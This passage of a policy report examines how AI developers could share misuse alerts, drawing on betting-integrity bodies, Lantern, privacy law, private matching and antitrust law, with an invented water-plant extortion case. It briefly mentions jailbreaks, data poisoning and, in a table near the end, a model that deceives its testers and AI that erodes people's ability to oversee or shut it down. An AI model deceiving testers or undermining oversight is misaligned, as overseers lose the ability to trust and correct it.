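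The remedy is to count records that existed before the alert and ignore opinions members formed after reading it. B's logs from Thursday qualify, because A's question on Tuesday could not have changed them. Every later message should carry the original case number, so the analyst can trace a suspicion back to whoever first observed something. Malta's regulator hides the source of an alert from operators, as the hub hides A's identity here. This protects the sender but prevents recipients from checking for repetition, so the hub has to check instead.

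### Acting without warning the suspect

By five o'clock, B wants to close the account, because nobody there wants to explain later why the company kept serving a suspected extortionist. But if the police are already watching this person, a ban could lead the suspect to destroy evidence or attack sooner. The typical sign of this mistake is that the suspect abandons accounts at several companies soon after one of them bans the suspect. That sign appears too late to undo the mistake, so developers need to check with the police before they close an account in a case like this.

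Two of IBIA's rules can conflict here. A member may face expulsion for tipping off a suspect, but also for continuing to take bets on a match it knows may be corrupt. Suspending betting on the whole match partly satisfies both rules because it stops the bets without singling out one customer, though a fixer may still guess the reason.

AI developers can do something similar. In this case, the police ask for a 48-hour delay, so A and B leave the accounts open but make their models stricter about water-plant control systems for all users. The suspect gets the same refusals as everyone else, including a few engineers with honest questions. The request for delay should come from a named officer and expire on a fixed date. Otherwise, a dangerous account could stay open for months because of a vague belief that the police might be interested. If the user were already inside the plant's network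 with a model's help, B should cut off access immediately and tell the police at the same time.

On Thursday evening, the police say they no longer need the delay. A and B each close their user's account based on their own logs. C has no account to close, so it keeps the codes until the alert lapses and will review any new customer who matches them. None of the three needs the hub's permission to act, and the hub can't order any of them to ban someone.

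### Leaks

The police operation depends on everyone who reads the alert keeping it secret. Suppose the name of the plant appears on social media on Wednesday. The hub withheld the name from C, so it can start looking for the source of the leak among its own staff, A, B and the police. A leak may also be less obvious, for example if the suspect suddenly stops using the phone number that A and B matched.

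Every employee with access to IBIA's platform must sign a confidentiality declaration, and IBIA can expel a member that fails to keep alerts confidential. An AI hub should add individual logins and a record of who opened each alert. It could also vary the wording slightly in each member's copy, so that a leaked passage shows which member's copy it came from. Once an alert has leaked, leaving accounts open does little to keep it secret, so the hub should tell the police and the affected members immediately.

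### When the user is innocent

In another version of this case, the user really is a security tester, and the ransom demand was part of a realistic drill. A and B close the accounts, and C turns the tester away a week later because the phone number matches. The tester loses three of the tools they need for work because of one misunderstanding, and each company can cite the other two companies' decisions as evidence that it was right.

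The hub can find such cases by comparing decisions. If two or more developers close accounts after the same alert, a second analyst should review the evidence within a few days. Closures are particularly doubtful when a developer's own file contains only the alert, as C's would. Each developer should have to record the evidence from its own service that justified the decision, much as COSMIC's banks must look beyond the information they receive. If the tester turns out to be innocent, the hub should ask each recipient of the alert to confirm that it has corrected its records. The members' agreement should also give the tester a way to appeal.

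COSMIC's practice of talking to the customer first might have prevented the problem, because the tester could have produced a contract with the plant within an hour. But asking an extortionist about their activity would have warned them. The developer should therefore check with the police and, if they don't object, ask the customer before deciding whether to close the account.

### Telling the sender what happened

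Developer A, which started the case, may never hear how it ended. If that happens often, A's reviewers will keep making the same mistakes, or they will send fewer alerts because nobody seems to read them. The hub would see either repeated false alarms of one type or a gradual fall in the number of alerts from A, even though A is finding as much misuse as before.

When IBIA considers an alert suspicious, it explains the reasons to all members and tells them what action it took. It also asks investigators for updates on behalf of members that have frozen winnings and need to know whether to pay them out. The code includes no similar commitment for alerts that turn out to be innocent. AI developers need feedback on those too, because a reviewer who learns that the contractor was genuine will know to look for a contract next time.

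The hub should therefore send a closing notice in every case, stating whether the case was confirmed, cleared or left unresolved, and why. The police may refuse to discuss an investigation for months. In that case the hub can tell A that the police have the report and won't comment, and set a date to ask them again.

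## Writing the data-sharing agreement

In the invented water-plant case, three developers exchanged a coded phone number, a summary of one user's requests and then an alert about that user. Before developers share such information about a real customer, they need to agree in writing on what each may send and what the others may do with it. IBIA puts these terms in its members' code of conduct, which includes a data processing agreement that binds every member. It also signs memoranda with regulators and other bodies.

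### The clauses in IBIA's code

The right-hand column of this table is a proposal for AI developers.

| Clause | IBIA's code | A version for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting members from betting fraud and helping authorities investigate match-fixing | A closed list of harms, with distillation listed separately |
| Fields | Names of players and officials, and sporting data | A list of permitted details for each type of message |
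| Who may see the data | Named contacts from each member's trading, integrity or security team | Safety and security staff, but not sales staff |
| Permitted uses | No closed list, but a ban on using alerts to bet | A closed list that covers action against users |
| Onward disclosure | To sports bodies, regulators and police, under written agreements | The same, plus a procedure for government demands |
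| Retention | Deletion when the processing ends, with no fixed period | 14 days for questions and 90 for alerts unless new evidence arrives, with a restricted log for auditors |
| Security | Encryption, codes in place of names, recovery after a failure, and regular tests | The same, plus a record of who opened each alert |
| Correction | IBIA helps members answer requests to see, correct or erase data | The sender must also correct every recipient's copy |
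| Audit | Members or their auditor may inspect IBIA | The hub's auditor may also inspect members |
| Sanctions | The board may suspend or expel a member | Lighter penalties as well, such as a temporary loss of access |
| Exit | The processing agreement lasts as long as membership | A departing member deletes other members' data and keeps its secrets |

Most of the changes are needed because IBIA's processing agreement covers sporting participants' personal data but excludes data about members' customers. When AI developers share alerts, the suspects are the developers' customers, so the agreement has to cover customer data.

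Penalties lighter than expulsion matter because a hub with six members would lose a sixth of its membership by expelling one. Terms for leaving are also important, since a developer that leaves may still hold hundreds of alerts about its rivals' customers. IBIA gives members at least eight weeks to implement changes to its code. That is reasonable for a new staff policy, but an AI hub would need a faster way to add a new type of attack to its list.

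The code also settles who is responsible if something goes wrong. European privacy law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. IBIA's members are joint controllers. IBIA is their processor and may act only on their documented instructions. The member that raises an alert is responsible for informing the people named in it and answering their requests. If someone complains to a different member, that member must respond.

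Anyone harmed can claim the full damages from any member involved, unless that member proves it was not responsible in any way. Suppose a court awards the security tester €30,000 because A sent a careless alert and B closed the account without checking it. B might have to pay the whole sum and then recover A's share from A. This protects the tester, but a small developer may hesitate to join if it might have to pay upfront for a much larger rival's mistake. The agreement could require large members to carry insurance that covers such claims.

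Under European law, a body's role depends on what it does, so calling the hub a processor may not make it one. The hub in the water-plant case weighs the evidence and decides whether to send an alert, so a regulator might treat it as another controller. Its founders should plan for that possibility and give the hub its own duty to answer users.

### Where a bettor's details go

IBIA's documents allow customer data to take a different route from the alert.

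| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Other members | The match, the unusual betting, and the names of players or officials |
| IBIA's analysts | The same, plus stakes and account profiles if they ask for them |
| Authorities, from IBIA | Its report on the suspicious betting, including the names of players or officials |
| Authorities, from the operator that took the bets | Customers' details, as far as the law allows |

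The operator therefore sends a bettor's name straight to the authorities, not to rival operators. If the law prevents an operator from giving customer data to a sports body, under the code it should give the data to its regulator and encourage the sports body to request it from the regulator.

The account profiles are a weak point because they can identify a customer without a name, for example if only one person in a small town opened an account that morning. IBIA's processing agreement excludes customers' personal data, so members must either remove anything identifying or rely on another legal basis. An agreement between AI developers should state which applies, since they will send such details more often.

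The Malta Gaming Authority's *FAQs* explain that some operators send customer data directly to sports bodies, because their terms and conditions allow it or they have a data-sharing agreement. Others will send it only through the Authority. The Authority asks only for data on accounts under its own licence. It passes this data to a sports body only if that body has a data-sharing agreement with the Authority and formally confirms that it is investigating possible match-fixing.

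IBIA has its own memorandum with the regulator, in force since 19 December 2019. IBIA gives the regulator's sports integrity unit information on suspicious betting under this memorandum, according to the Malta Gaming Authority's *IBIA and MGA sign betting integrity cooperation agreement* (2019). The announcement gives no terms for retention, correction or onward disclosure. IBIA's members have authorised it to sign such memoranda on their behalf, so operators don't each have to negotiate with every regulator and sports body.

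Memoranda differ in what they permit. IBIA's three-year memorandum with the African iGaming Alliance, signed in November 2025, provides for anonymised alerts, according to Focus Gaming News' *AIA and IBIA sign MOU to strengthen integrity in African betting*. A memorandum between the Gambling Regulatory Authority of Ireland and a regulator in Gibraltar creates no binding obligations and leaves any sharing of personal or commercial information to a separate agreement. Before relying on a memorandum, a developer should check that it authorises sharing the data they want to send.

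### What the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers

The Forum's agreement of March 2025 covers three categories of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes them as follows:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
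- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them. This includes information about who may be behind an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

The agreement clearly covers jailbreaks, and it probably covers distillation campaigns run through false accounts as a form of unauthorised access. But a customer who uses an ordinary paid account to write affectionate messages for a romance scam has found no flaw, has permission to use the model, and poses little large-scale danger. The agreement may therefore leave out much of the everyday misuse that developers find, although its narrow scope also makes users' data easier to protect.

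The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security:

| Aim | Permitted uses |
|---|---|
| Finding attacks | Threat detection; monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access |
| Fixing weaknesses | Better safeguards; checks of a company's own systems |
| Preparing staff | Incident response plans; internal safety guidance |
| Improving models | Safety evaluations; safety research; safer model development |

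The list allows members to build profiles of attackers but doesn't mention closing a user's account. A member could argue that a ban counts as threat detection and security, and a banned user could dispute that. An agreement about users should settle this by permitting a ban only on evidence from the developer's own records, as proposed earlier.

Members may use shared information to generate artificial training examples that address known safety gaps in their models. If those examples draw on a real person's conversation and the alert turns out to be wrong, the developer can delete the alert but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model. The simplest solution is for the agreement to allow training on attack methods but not on customer data.

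The Forum's public documents don't explain whether members may share personal data, how long they may keep it, how they correct mistakes, or what happens when a member breaks the rules or leaves. The agreement itself may cover these points. They matter little when an alert describes a jailbreak, but more when it describes a "potential threat actor", which may be a person. The Forum could publish the rules that protect users, so that outsiders could judge them, without revealing any attack.

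### Lantern, the nearest precedent

Lantern, which technology companies use to share signals about online child sexual exploitation and abuse, already does much of what an AI hub would do for misuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, runs it, and Meta hosts the database. Lantern had 31 members at the end of 2025 and now has 35, including OpenAI, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. TikTok announced a partnership with Lantern in September 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok commits to expanded child protection initiatives*).

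A company that finds abuse acts on its own platform first and can then upload a signal for others to check. The signal may be a web address, a code for a known image, or account details. In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was distributing abuse images and seemed to be paying for access to children. Those signals led the payments company Block to 18 connected Cash App accounts, which it closed and reported. Block would have struggled to recognise the payments as abuse-related without Meta's information, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

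The 2024 figures below come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals containing account information | About 53,000 | 6,941 |
| Accounts that recipients acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |

Lantern's total signals more than tripled, but signals about accounts fell by 87% and action against accounts fell by 69%. Most of the growth came from web addresses and image codes. The Tech Coalition warns that changes in how companies record results affect the comparison. It adds that reporting is voluntary, so the true totals may be higher. It now wants members to send several details about each offender, because this makes a recipient more likely to find a match.

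Targeted sharing looks more promising. In a 2024 trial, one platform sent another the usernames that offenders had advertised as contacts for more abuse material. The second platform acted on 73.5% of the usernames. The rest may have included innocent people, abandoned accounts, and offenders who had left no evidence there.

Lantern's reports don't show how many people it wrongly flagged. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, of which 453 contained account information, but these figures combine mistakes with signals that had reached their time limit. An AI hub should count mistaken and expired signals separately, and should also count the accounts its members restore on appeal.

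Lantern's safeguards are stricter than any in the Forum's public documents. A person must review each signal before upload and label it with a type of abuse from a shared list. The recipient must then find a violation of its own policies before it acts. If the suspected offender is a child, the sender takes extra care to verify the case, and the signal goes only to the company directly involved. Financial companies can receive signals but not send them. In 2024, their trial used a separate database, so they couldn't browse the rest of Lantern.

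The Tech Coalition also checks its members every year through training, a compliance survey and an assessment of how they protect data. One of the 26 companies enrolled in 2024 failed to meet the requirements and had to leave. Three members reported receiving requests for information related to Lantern that year. The Tech Coalition's own policy is to reject government requests where possible and otherwise disclose as little as the law allows.

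Written rules may not change what a busy reviewer does. The *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023), which the Tech Coalition commissioned from the consultancy BSR before the launch, warned that some members might act on signals automatically without verifying them. It also warned that several companies could act on the same mistake and shut someone out of much of their online life. An auditor could test for unverified closures by sampling closed accounts and checking whether each file contains evidence from the company's own platform.

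Child abuse images are also easier to define than most AI misuse. Yet even in child protection, BSR found no agreed definition of grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child to abuse them. In some places, people have accused LGBT users of grooming merely for discussing sexual orientation. AI developers could similarly disagree about what counts as "extremism" or "malware". A hub should start with harms for which members can write clear examples, and require a new agreement before adding others.

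### Privacy law in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to developers anywhere in the world that offer their services to people in the EU. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including a phone number, a network address linked to an account, and a reviewer's opinion that the account holder is a scammer. Fines for serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

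A developer that shares data without consent will usually rely on its "legitimate interests". It must have a lawful purpose, need the data to achieve it, and check that the user's interests don't outweigh its own. The regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Developer A could probably justify sending a coded phone number to ask about a planned attack on a water plant, but it would struggle to justify sending every account its detector flagged, since almost all of them belonged to innocent users.

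Stricter rules apply to information about criminal offences, which a company may use only if EU or national law authorises it. National laws differ, including on how they treat suspicions, so an alert that calls someone a suspected extortionist may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Describing what the user did is safer than naming a crime, though the rule may still apply.

The GDPR also gives special protection to information about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and sexual orientation. Legitimate interests alone are not enough to share it. This is a much bigger problem for AI developers than for bookmakers, because a betting record mostly shows what someone staked and when, while a conversation with an AI model may include a diagnosis, an affair, an employer's secrets, and details about a relative who has never used the service. The conversation may also be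 fiction, which a stranger reading an extract could mistake for a confession.

For this reason, the agreement should prohibit members from sending full conversations to one another. A reviewer could instead write "asked four times how to enter the plant's control system unnoticed" and leave out that the user mentioned taking antidepressants. If the exact words matter, the developer can give them to the police under the applicable law, much as a betting operator sends customer details directly to a regulator.

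European data can go to an American hub only with a recognised legal safeguard. IBIA uses standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission and signs them on its members' behalf.

Britain has its own version of the GDPR. British law treats an allegation of a crime as criminal-offence data, but has a specific exception for preventing or detecting unlawful acts. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets companies use ordinary personal data to prevent crime without weighing that purpose against the user's interests. They must still show that they need the data and follow the special rules for health and other sensitive information.

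The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing their contents. Exceptions include user consent and disclosures needed to protect the company's own rights or property. The Act lets these companies share other account records more freely with private companies than with the government, which generally needs legal process or an exception, such as an emergency. It is unclear how far the Act applies to conversations with an AI model, so a cautious developer would assume that it does.

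American developers must also follow their own privacy policies, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that shares data in ways its policy rules out. State laws add further duties. California's lets residents see, correct and delete their data, with exceptions that include security. A developer's privacy policy should therefore tell customers that it may share signs of misuse with other companies, and name the hub. Lantern already requires its members to have a public policy that explains such sharing.

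### Hashing and private matching

The codes in the water-plant case were hashes. Lantern's members also use hashes to recognise known abuse images, which works well because nobody could try every possible image to find the one that produced a given hash.

Hashing protects phone numbers much less, because any member with the secret key can try guesses until one matches. If the member can guess the area code of an American number, only ten million possibilities remain, and a computer that hashes a million per second can try them all in ten seconds.

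Private set intersection is a better method. It lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one version, each company disguises its entries with its own secret number, then uses that number to disguise the other company's already disguised entries. The result is the same whichever number is applied first, so an entry on both lists ends up looking the same.

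In this small example, A wants to check customers 7 and 10, while B's customers are 10 and 12. A's secret number is 3 and B's is 9. To disguise an entry, a company raises it to the power of its secret number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. For instance, A turns 10 into 11 because 10³ is 1,000, which leaves a remainder of 11.

| Entry | After its owner's step | After the other company's step |
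|---|---|---|
| A's customer 7 | 21 | 17 |
| A's customer 10 | 11 | 19 |
| B's customer 10 | 20 | 19 |
| B's customer 12 | 4 | 18 |

B returns A's disguised entries in the order it received them, so A can see that its second customer matches one of B's. A has seen customer 12 only as 4 and 18, and B has learned only that A asked about two people. Anyone could break this toy version by trying every secret number, but real systems use numbers too large for that to be practical.

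A can no longer test millions of phone numbers on its own computer, because checking a guess requires B's secret number. A has to send each guess to B, which can limit how many it accepts. At 100 a day, testing all ten billion ten-digit numbers would take about 274,000 years.

Private matching doesn't stop A from searching for people it has no reason to suspect, such as a journalist or a customer it hopes to win from B. A should therefore have to record a case number and a reason for each search, and an auditor should check a sample. Like hashing, private matching finds only exact matches.

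It also doesn't remove the need to comply with privacy law. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify the person. That ruling could help a hub that only passes on codes it can't read, but it won't help a developer that finds a match, because the match identifies the developer's own customer.

### How a wrongly flagged user could find out and appeal

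People can't challenge an alert they don't know about. Under the GDPR, a company that gets someone's personal data from a third party must normally tell that person within a month, but it can delay or withhold the notice if giving it would seriously impair the purpose of using the data. IBIA bans tip-offs to suspects and tells members not to give an IBIA investigation as the reason for withholding a payout. A bettor whose winnings are frozen may therefore not know that an alert was involved.

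There are good reasons for secrecy. If the extortionist in the water-plant case learned that a phone number had connected the two accounts, they would use a different number for the next account. BSR adds that openness could help wrongdoers manipulate a shared system and could prompt governments to demand its data.

These reasons are strong during an investigation but weaker after a developer closes an account, because by then the user knows something is wrong. The developer can explain the decision without revealing the phone number or which rival sent the alert. BSR recommends a layered approach, in which the public gets some information and a selected group gets more. For an appeal, the user could learn what violation is alleged, and an independent reviewer could see the whole file.

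American credit-reporting law offers a useful model. A lender that rejects someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, and the agency must generally investigate a dispute within 30 days. An AI agreement could work in a similar way, with these time limits as a starting point:

1. When B closes an account, it tells the user which rule they appear to have broken, whether information from the hub contributed, and how to appeal. If the police have asked for a delay, B sends this notice when the delay ends.
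2. Someone at B who had no part in the decision reviews it within 14 days, using B's own evidence and anything the user supplies, such as a contract with the water plant.
3. If the user disputes the alert itself, the hub marks it as disputed for every recipient, and A has seven days to check its evidence again.
4. If A was wrong, the hub has every recipient correct its records, as in the tester's case, and review any action it took.
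5. If A and B stand by their decisions, the user can go to a reviewer whom neither company employs and who can order a correction.

The fourth step addresses a weakness in Lantern. Its members must offer appeals and remove signals that are no longer valid, but only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. A recipient can report a mistake through feedback, but the signal stays until the uploader acts. The GDPR requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to inform everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A hub makes notifying recipients easier because it has a record of who received each alert.

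Many users will never receive a closure notice, because developers will search for their details and take no action. These users should be able to ask the hub whether it has information about them. A scammer could also ask, to find out whether anyone had noticed. The hub could therefore tell both people with no record and people under active investigation that it has nothing it can disclose. The independent reviewer would check every record the hub withheld and set a date to look at it again. An innocent user would still get an unsatisfying reply, but someone outside the companies would have examined the accusation.

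## Staying within competition law

An alert can satisfy privacy law and still break competition (antitrust) law. It prohibits agreements between rivals that harm competition, and the members of an AI hub are rivals because they sell similar models to the same customers. Their lawyers worry that staff might use a private channel to discuss other matters, and that if several members ban the same customer after an alert, a court could treat the bans as a joint decision.

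### How an exchange of information can harm customers

Suppose Developers A and B each charge $20 a month for a subscription. A is considering cutting its price to $15 because it fears B will do so first. If B tells A that it plans no price changes before the summer, A no longer has that reason to cut. Neither company has promised anything, but customers may pay $5 a month more than they otherwise would. Similarly, a developer that knows its rival's next model won't be released for six months can take longer to release its own.

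Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, a plaintiff must prove some form of agreement. The agreement need not be written, and a court can infer one when companies exchange sensitive information and then behave similarly. In 1969, the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that had told one another, on request, the latest prices they charged particular customers.

The penalties explain why company lawyers are so cautious. Injured customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each overpaid by $1 a month for a year (invented figures), the loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies involved, and that company would have no right under federal law to recover the others' shares.

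In 1925, the US Supreme Court ruled on an arrangement similar to an alert system. Cement makers sold builders contracts that fixed the price of cement for a single construction job. Some builders signed contracts with several makers for the same job, and when the market price rose, they claimed far more cement at the fixed price than the job needed. Each maker saw only its own contract, much as each betting operator sees only part of a fixer's stake. The makers told one another about these contracts to expose the fraud, and the Court held that this was lawful.

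### Illegal outright, or judged by its effects

American courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal regardless of their effects, mainly agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. A company can't defend itself by showing that its prices stayed reasonable.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, for example by making their products more secure. The plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

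An exchange of jailbreaks should do well under this test, because rivals learn almost nothing about each other's prices and each developer can use the jailbreaks to fix its own model. But courts look more closely at information exchanges in markets with few sellers, and only a handful of companies offer the most capable models.

A safety purpose is a weaker defence under competition law than a safety team might expect. An association of professional engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may prevent agencies from weighing harm to competition against other kinds of benefit. A hub's founders should therefore be able to explain how alerts improve members' products,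 as well as how they protect the public.

### Agreeing to refuse a customer

A developer can normally refuse a customer for its own reasons. The legal risk rises sharply if several developers agree to refuse the same customer, because that customer can't simply go to a competitor.

The leading American case involved copying similar to distillation. In the 1930s, dress designers complained that other manufacturers were copying their designs and selling the copies cheaply, so they agreed not to supply shops that sold them. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that this boycott was illegal, and would have been even if the copying had broken the law. Developers that jointly cut off a company for copying their models would face the same objection, particularly if the company competed with them.

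Courts have since become more flexible. They are most likely to condemn a joint refusal outright when the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. Access to the leading AI models could meet that description.

The hard cases arise when several developers ban the same person after the same alert without having agreed to. A 2011 federal appeals court decision is somewhat reassuring. Several finance companies had discussed the creditworthiness of a struggling clothing retailer and then limited its credit, and the retailer later went bankrupt. The court dismissed the claim against them because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that they agreed on what to do. Developers can rely on this distinction between sharing information and agreeing on a response only if their records show that each decided for itself.

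### What members can share

The table below is a cautious reading of American law, and the details of a case could move an item up or down.

| Information | Risk | Main concern | A safer way to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack methods and jailbreaks | Likely safe | The description may reveal an unreleased model | Remove the model's name, launch date and test scores |
| Identifiers of an account linked to specific misuse | Doubtful | Rivals could use them as sales leads or all refuse the same person | Send codes for one case at a time, through the hub |
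| A customer's total usage or spending | Doubtful to dangerous | It reveals a rival's business with that customer | Count only the suspicious requests |
| Release dates and development plans | Dangerous | A rival can relax its own efforts | Leave them out |
| Prices, discounts and costs | Dangerous | Rivals can match prices without an open agreement | Never send them |
| An agreement to ban a customer | Dangerous | It may be an illegal boycott | Each developer decides from its own evidence |

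The first row is easy to get wrong because safety staff often find jailbreaks while testing unreleased models. If they write in an alert that a jailbreak "works on the model we're launching in March", they disclose the model's release date.

Members need to take similar care with numerical triggers. They can agree that 167 flagged requests in a month justify querying the hub, because that number only determines when they share information. If they agreed to close every account that reached 500, they would be setting a common policy on whom to serve.

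### How betting systems keep commercial data apart

In betting, the odds are the price, so an alert about a suspicious market always comes close to disclosing commercially sensitive information. Most online odds are public, which reduces this risk. How much each operator has taken in bets, and from whom, is more sensitive, and members share that only with IBIA.

This separation also removes the temptation to use alerts against skilled customers. Many bookmakers dislike customers who win regularly through skill, and restrict their stakes. If operators exchanged customers' names whenever a bet looked too clever, they could end up with a shared blacklist of skilled bettors who had done nothing wrong. Distillation alerts carry the same danger, because a startup that queries a model heavily to compare it with its own could end up on a list of suspected copiers.

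IBIA leaves the decision to suspend betting to each operator, but its code says members should seriously consider suspending it. An AI hub should be more careful about recommendations. European competition law applies to decisions by associations of companies as well as to contracts between them, and even a non-binding recommendation can count as such a decision. The hub can report that two accounts match, and how confident it is in the match, without suggesting that members close them.

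New Jersey and Louisiana legally require betting operators to exchange reports of unusual betting through a monitor. An operator there can cite this duty to justify sending information to its rivals. AI developers have no equivalent duty, which is one reason their lawyers hesitate over messages that a New Jersey bookmaker would send routinely.

### What American law already protects

Companies had the same antitrust fear about sharing cybersecurity information more than a decade ago. In April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, uncertainty remained because a statement by federal agencies doesn't stop private lawsuits or state-law claims, and Congress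 passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust law when they share certain cybersecurity information, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes. It does not permit boycotts or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

The Act is in force under an extension that ends on 11 December 2026. Its long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025, and since then it has depended on short-term funding bills. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to renew the protections until 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing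 law through defense authorization*.

The obstacle to a long-term renewal of the Act is a dispute about online speech and has little to do with competition. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, refuses to support one without a provision to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). One renewal bill would have protected companies retroactively for sharing during a lapse, but a developer that keeps sharing after the Act expires can't be sure that a later renewal will do the same.

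Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much under the short-term extensions. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. It is more likely to deter a new AI hub than an alliance with years of practice.

It is also unclear how much AI misuse the Act covers. Its definition of a cyber threat indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, which could describe a jailbreak, and a stolen API key looks like an ordinary cybersecurity problem. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI but would like Congress to add distillation. Just Security takes the stricter view that the Act does not cover the current AI risks. A cautious developer might rely on the Act for stolen keys and attacks on its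 own systems, but not for distillation through paid accounts, and certainly not for romance scams.

In late 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, and developers lost another source of reassurance. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they explained how the agencies would assess a joint project. The agencies have since asked for comments on a replacement, and several research groups urged them to include AI security in it.

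A company can still ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. In October 2014, the department told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a planned platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. The department's answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs and often takes months. That is too slow for reviewing a single alert but reasonable for reviewing the rules of a permanent hub.

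Joining a government council does not necessarily protect a developer from liability under competition law. ANCHOR-CI, a US council for cooperation on critical infrastructure, leaves a gap in liability protection for companies that take part, and an agreement between rivals does not become lawful just because officials are present. A developer should check which statute, if any, protects a discussion before joining it.

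### Identifying distillation without discussing how to stop it

Antitrust concerns have limited what the Frontier Model Forum's members discuss. In June 2026 testimony to Congress, quoted by Just Security, the Forum's executive director, Meserole, said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to even talking about how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to ...".

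Account indicators and traffic patterns help a developer recognise a campaign, but its operators can move to another pool of accounts, as Alibaba did. Developers might do better if they could also compare which defences had worked. Much of that discussion seems defensible under the rule of reason. For example, one developer could explain that it slows down accounts that send thousands of near-identical prompts, and another could decide for itself whether to do the same. An agreement between them to cut off all customers of a certain reseller would be much riskier.

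The evidence that antitrust law is the main obstacle comes largely from people who want it changed. Just Security says that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' concerns in off-the-record meetings, but accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. The article discloses that its writers worked on a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which contributed to the 2026 bill and supports it. Lawfare argues more generally that perceived risk alone can deter a cautious company. A developer that prefers to keep its methods secret can also use antitrust law as an excuse, and an outsider can't easily tell whether its motive is secrecy or legal caution.

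### The 2026 bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. Two representatives, one from each party, introduced a House version the same day. It would create an exemption modelled on the 2015 Act for six kinds of AI security risk:

- theft, distillation, weaponisation or hidden development of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by companies they control, where this seriously threatens national security
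- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- disruption of critical infrastructure with significant effects on security, health or safety
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI to do so, in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weaknesses that let someone gain unauthorised access, if this creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

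This list covers grave dangers, and much of what developers find every day falls outside it. The next table applies the bill's wording to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Would the bill protect an alert? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user planning to break into a water plant | Probably | Disruption of critical infrastructure |
| The covert platform for virologists | Probably, if the help could substantially advance a weapon | Biological weapons |
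| Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills | Probably | Distillation by a Chinese company, and offensive cyber weapons |
| A model that deceives its testers | Possibly | Loss of oversight, if the effect is substantial |
| Dating apps with invented personas | No | Ordinary fraud is not on the list |
| Political posts from a single user in Kenya | No | Influence operations are not on the list |

A developer could still share alerts about the last two under ordinary antitrust law. But staff might assume that anything outside the list was forbidden and stop sending alerts about scams. Congress could prevent this by stating that the exemption does not narrow what the law already allows.

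To qualify for the exemption, companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Under the bill's definition of that phrase, other purposes can play no more than an insubstantial part. In a lawsuit, companies would have to prove this on the balance of probabilities. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The protection for sharing does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of prices and costs.

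Distillation alerts could be hard to defend under the purpose test because they protect a developer's revenue as well as national security. Plaintiffs would quote the developers' own complaints about lost profits. An alert about a campaign like Zhipu's would be easier to defend than most.

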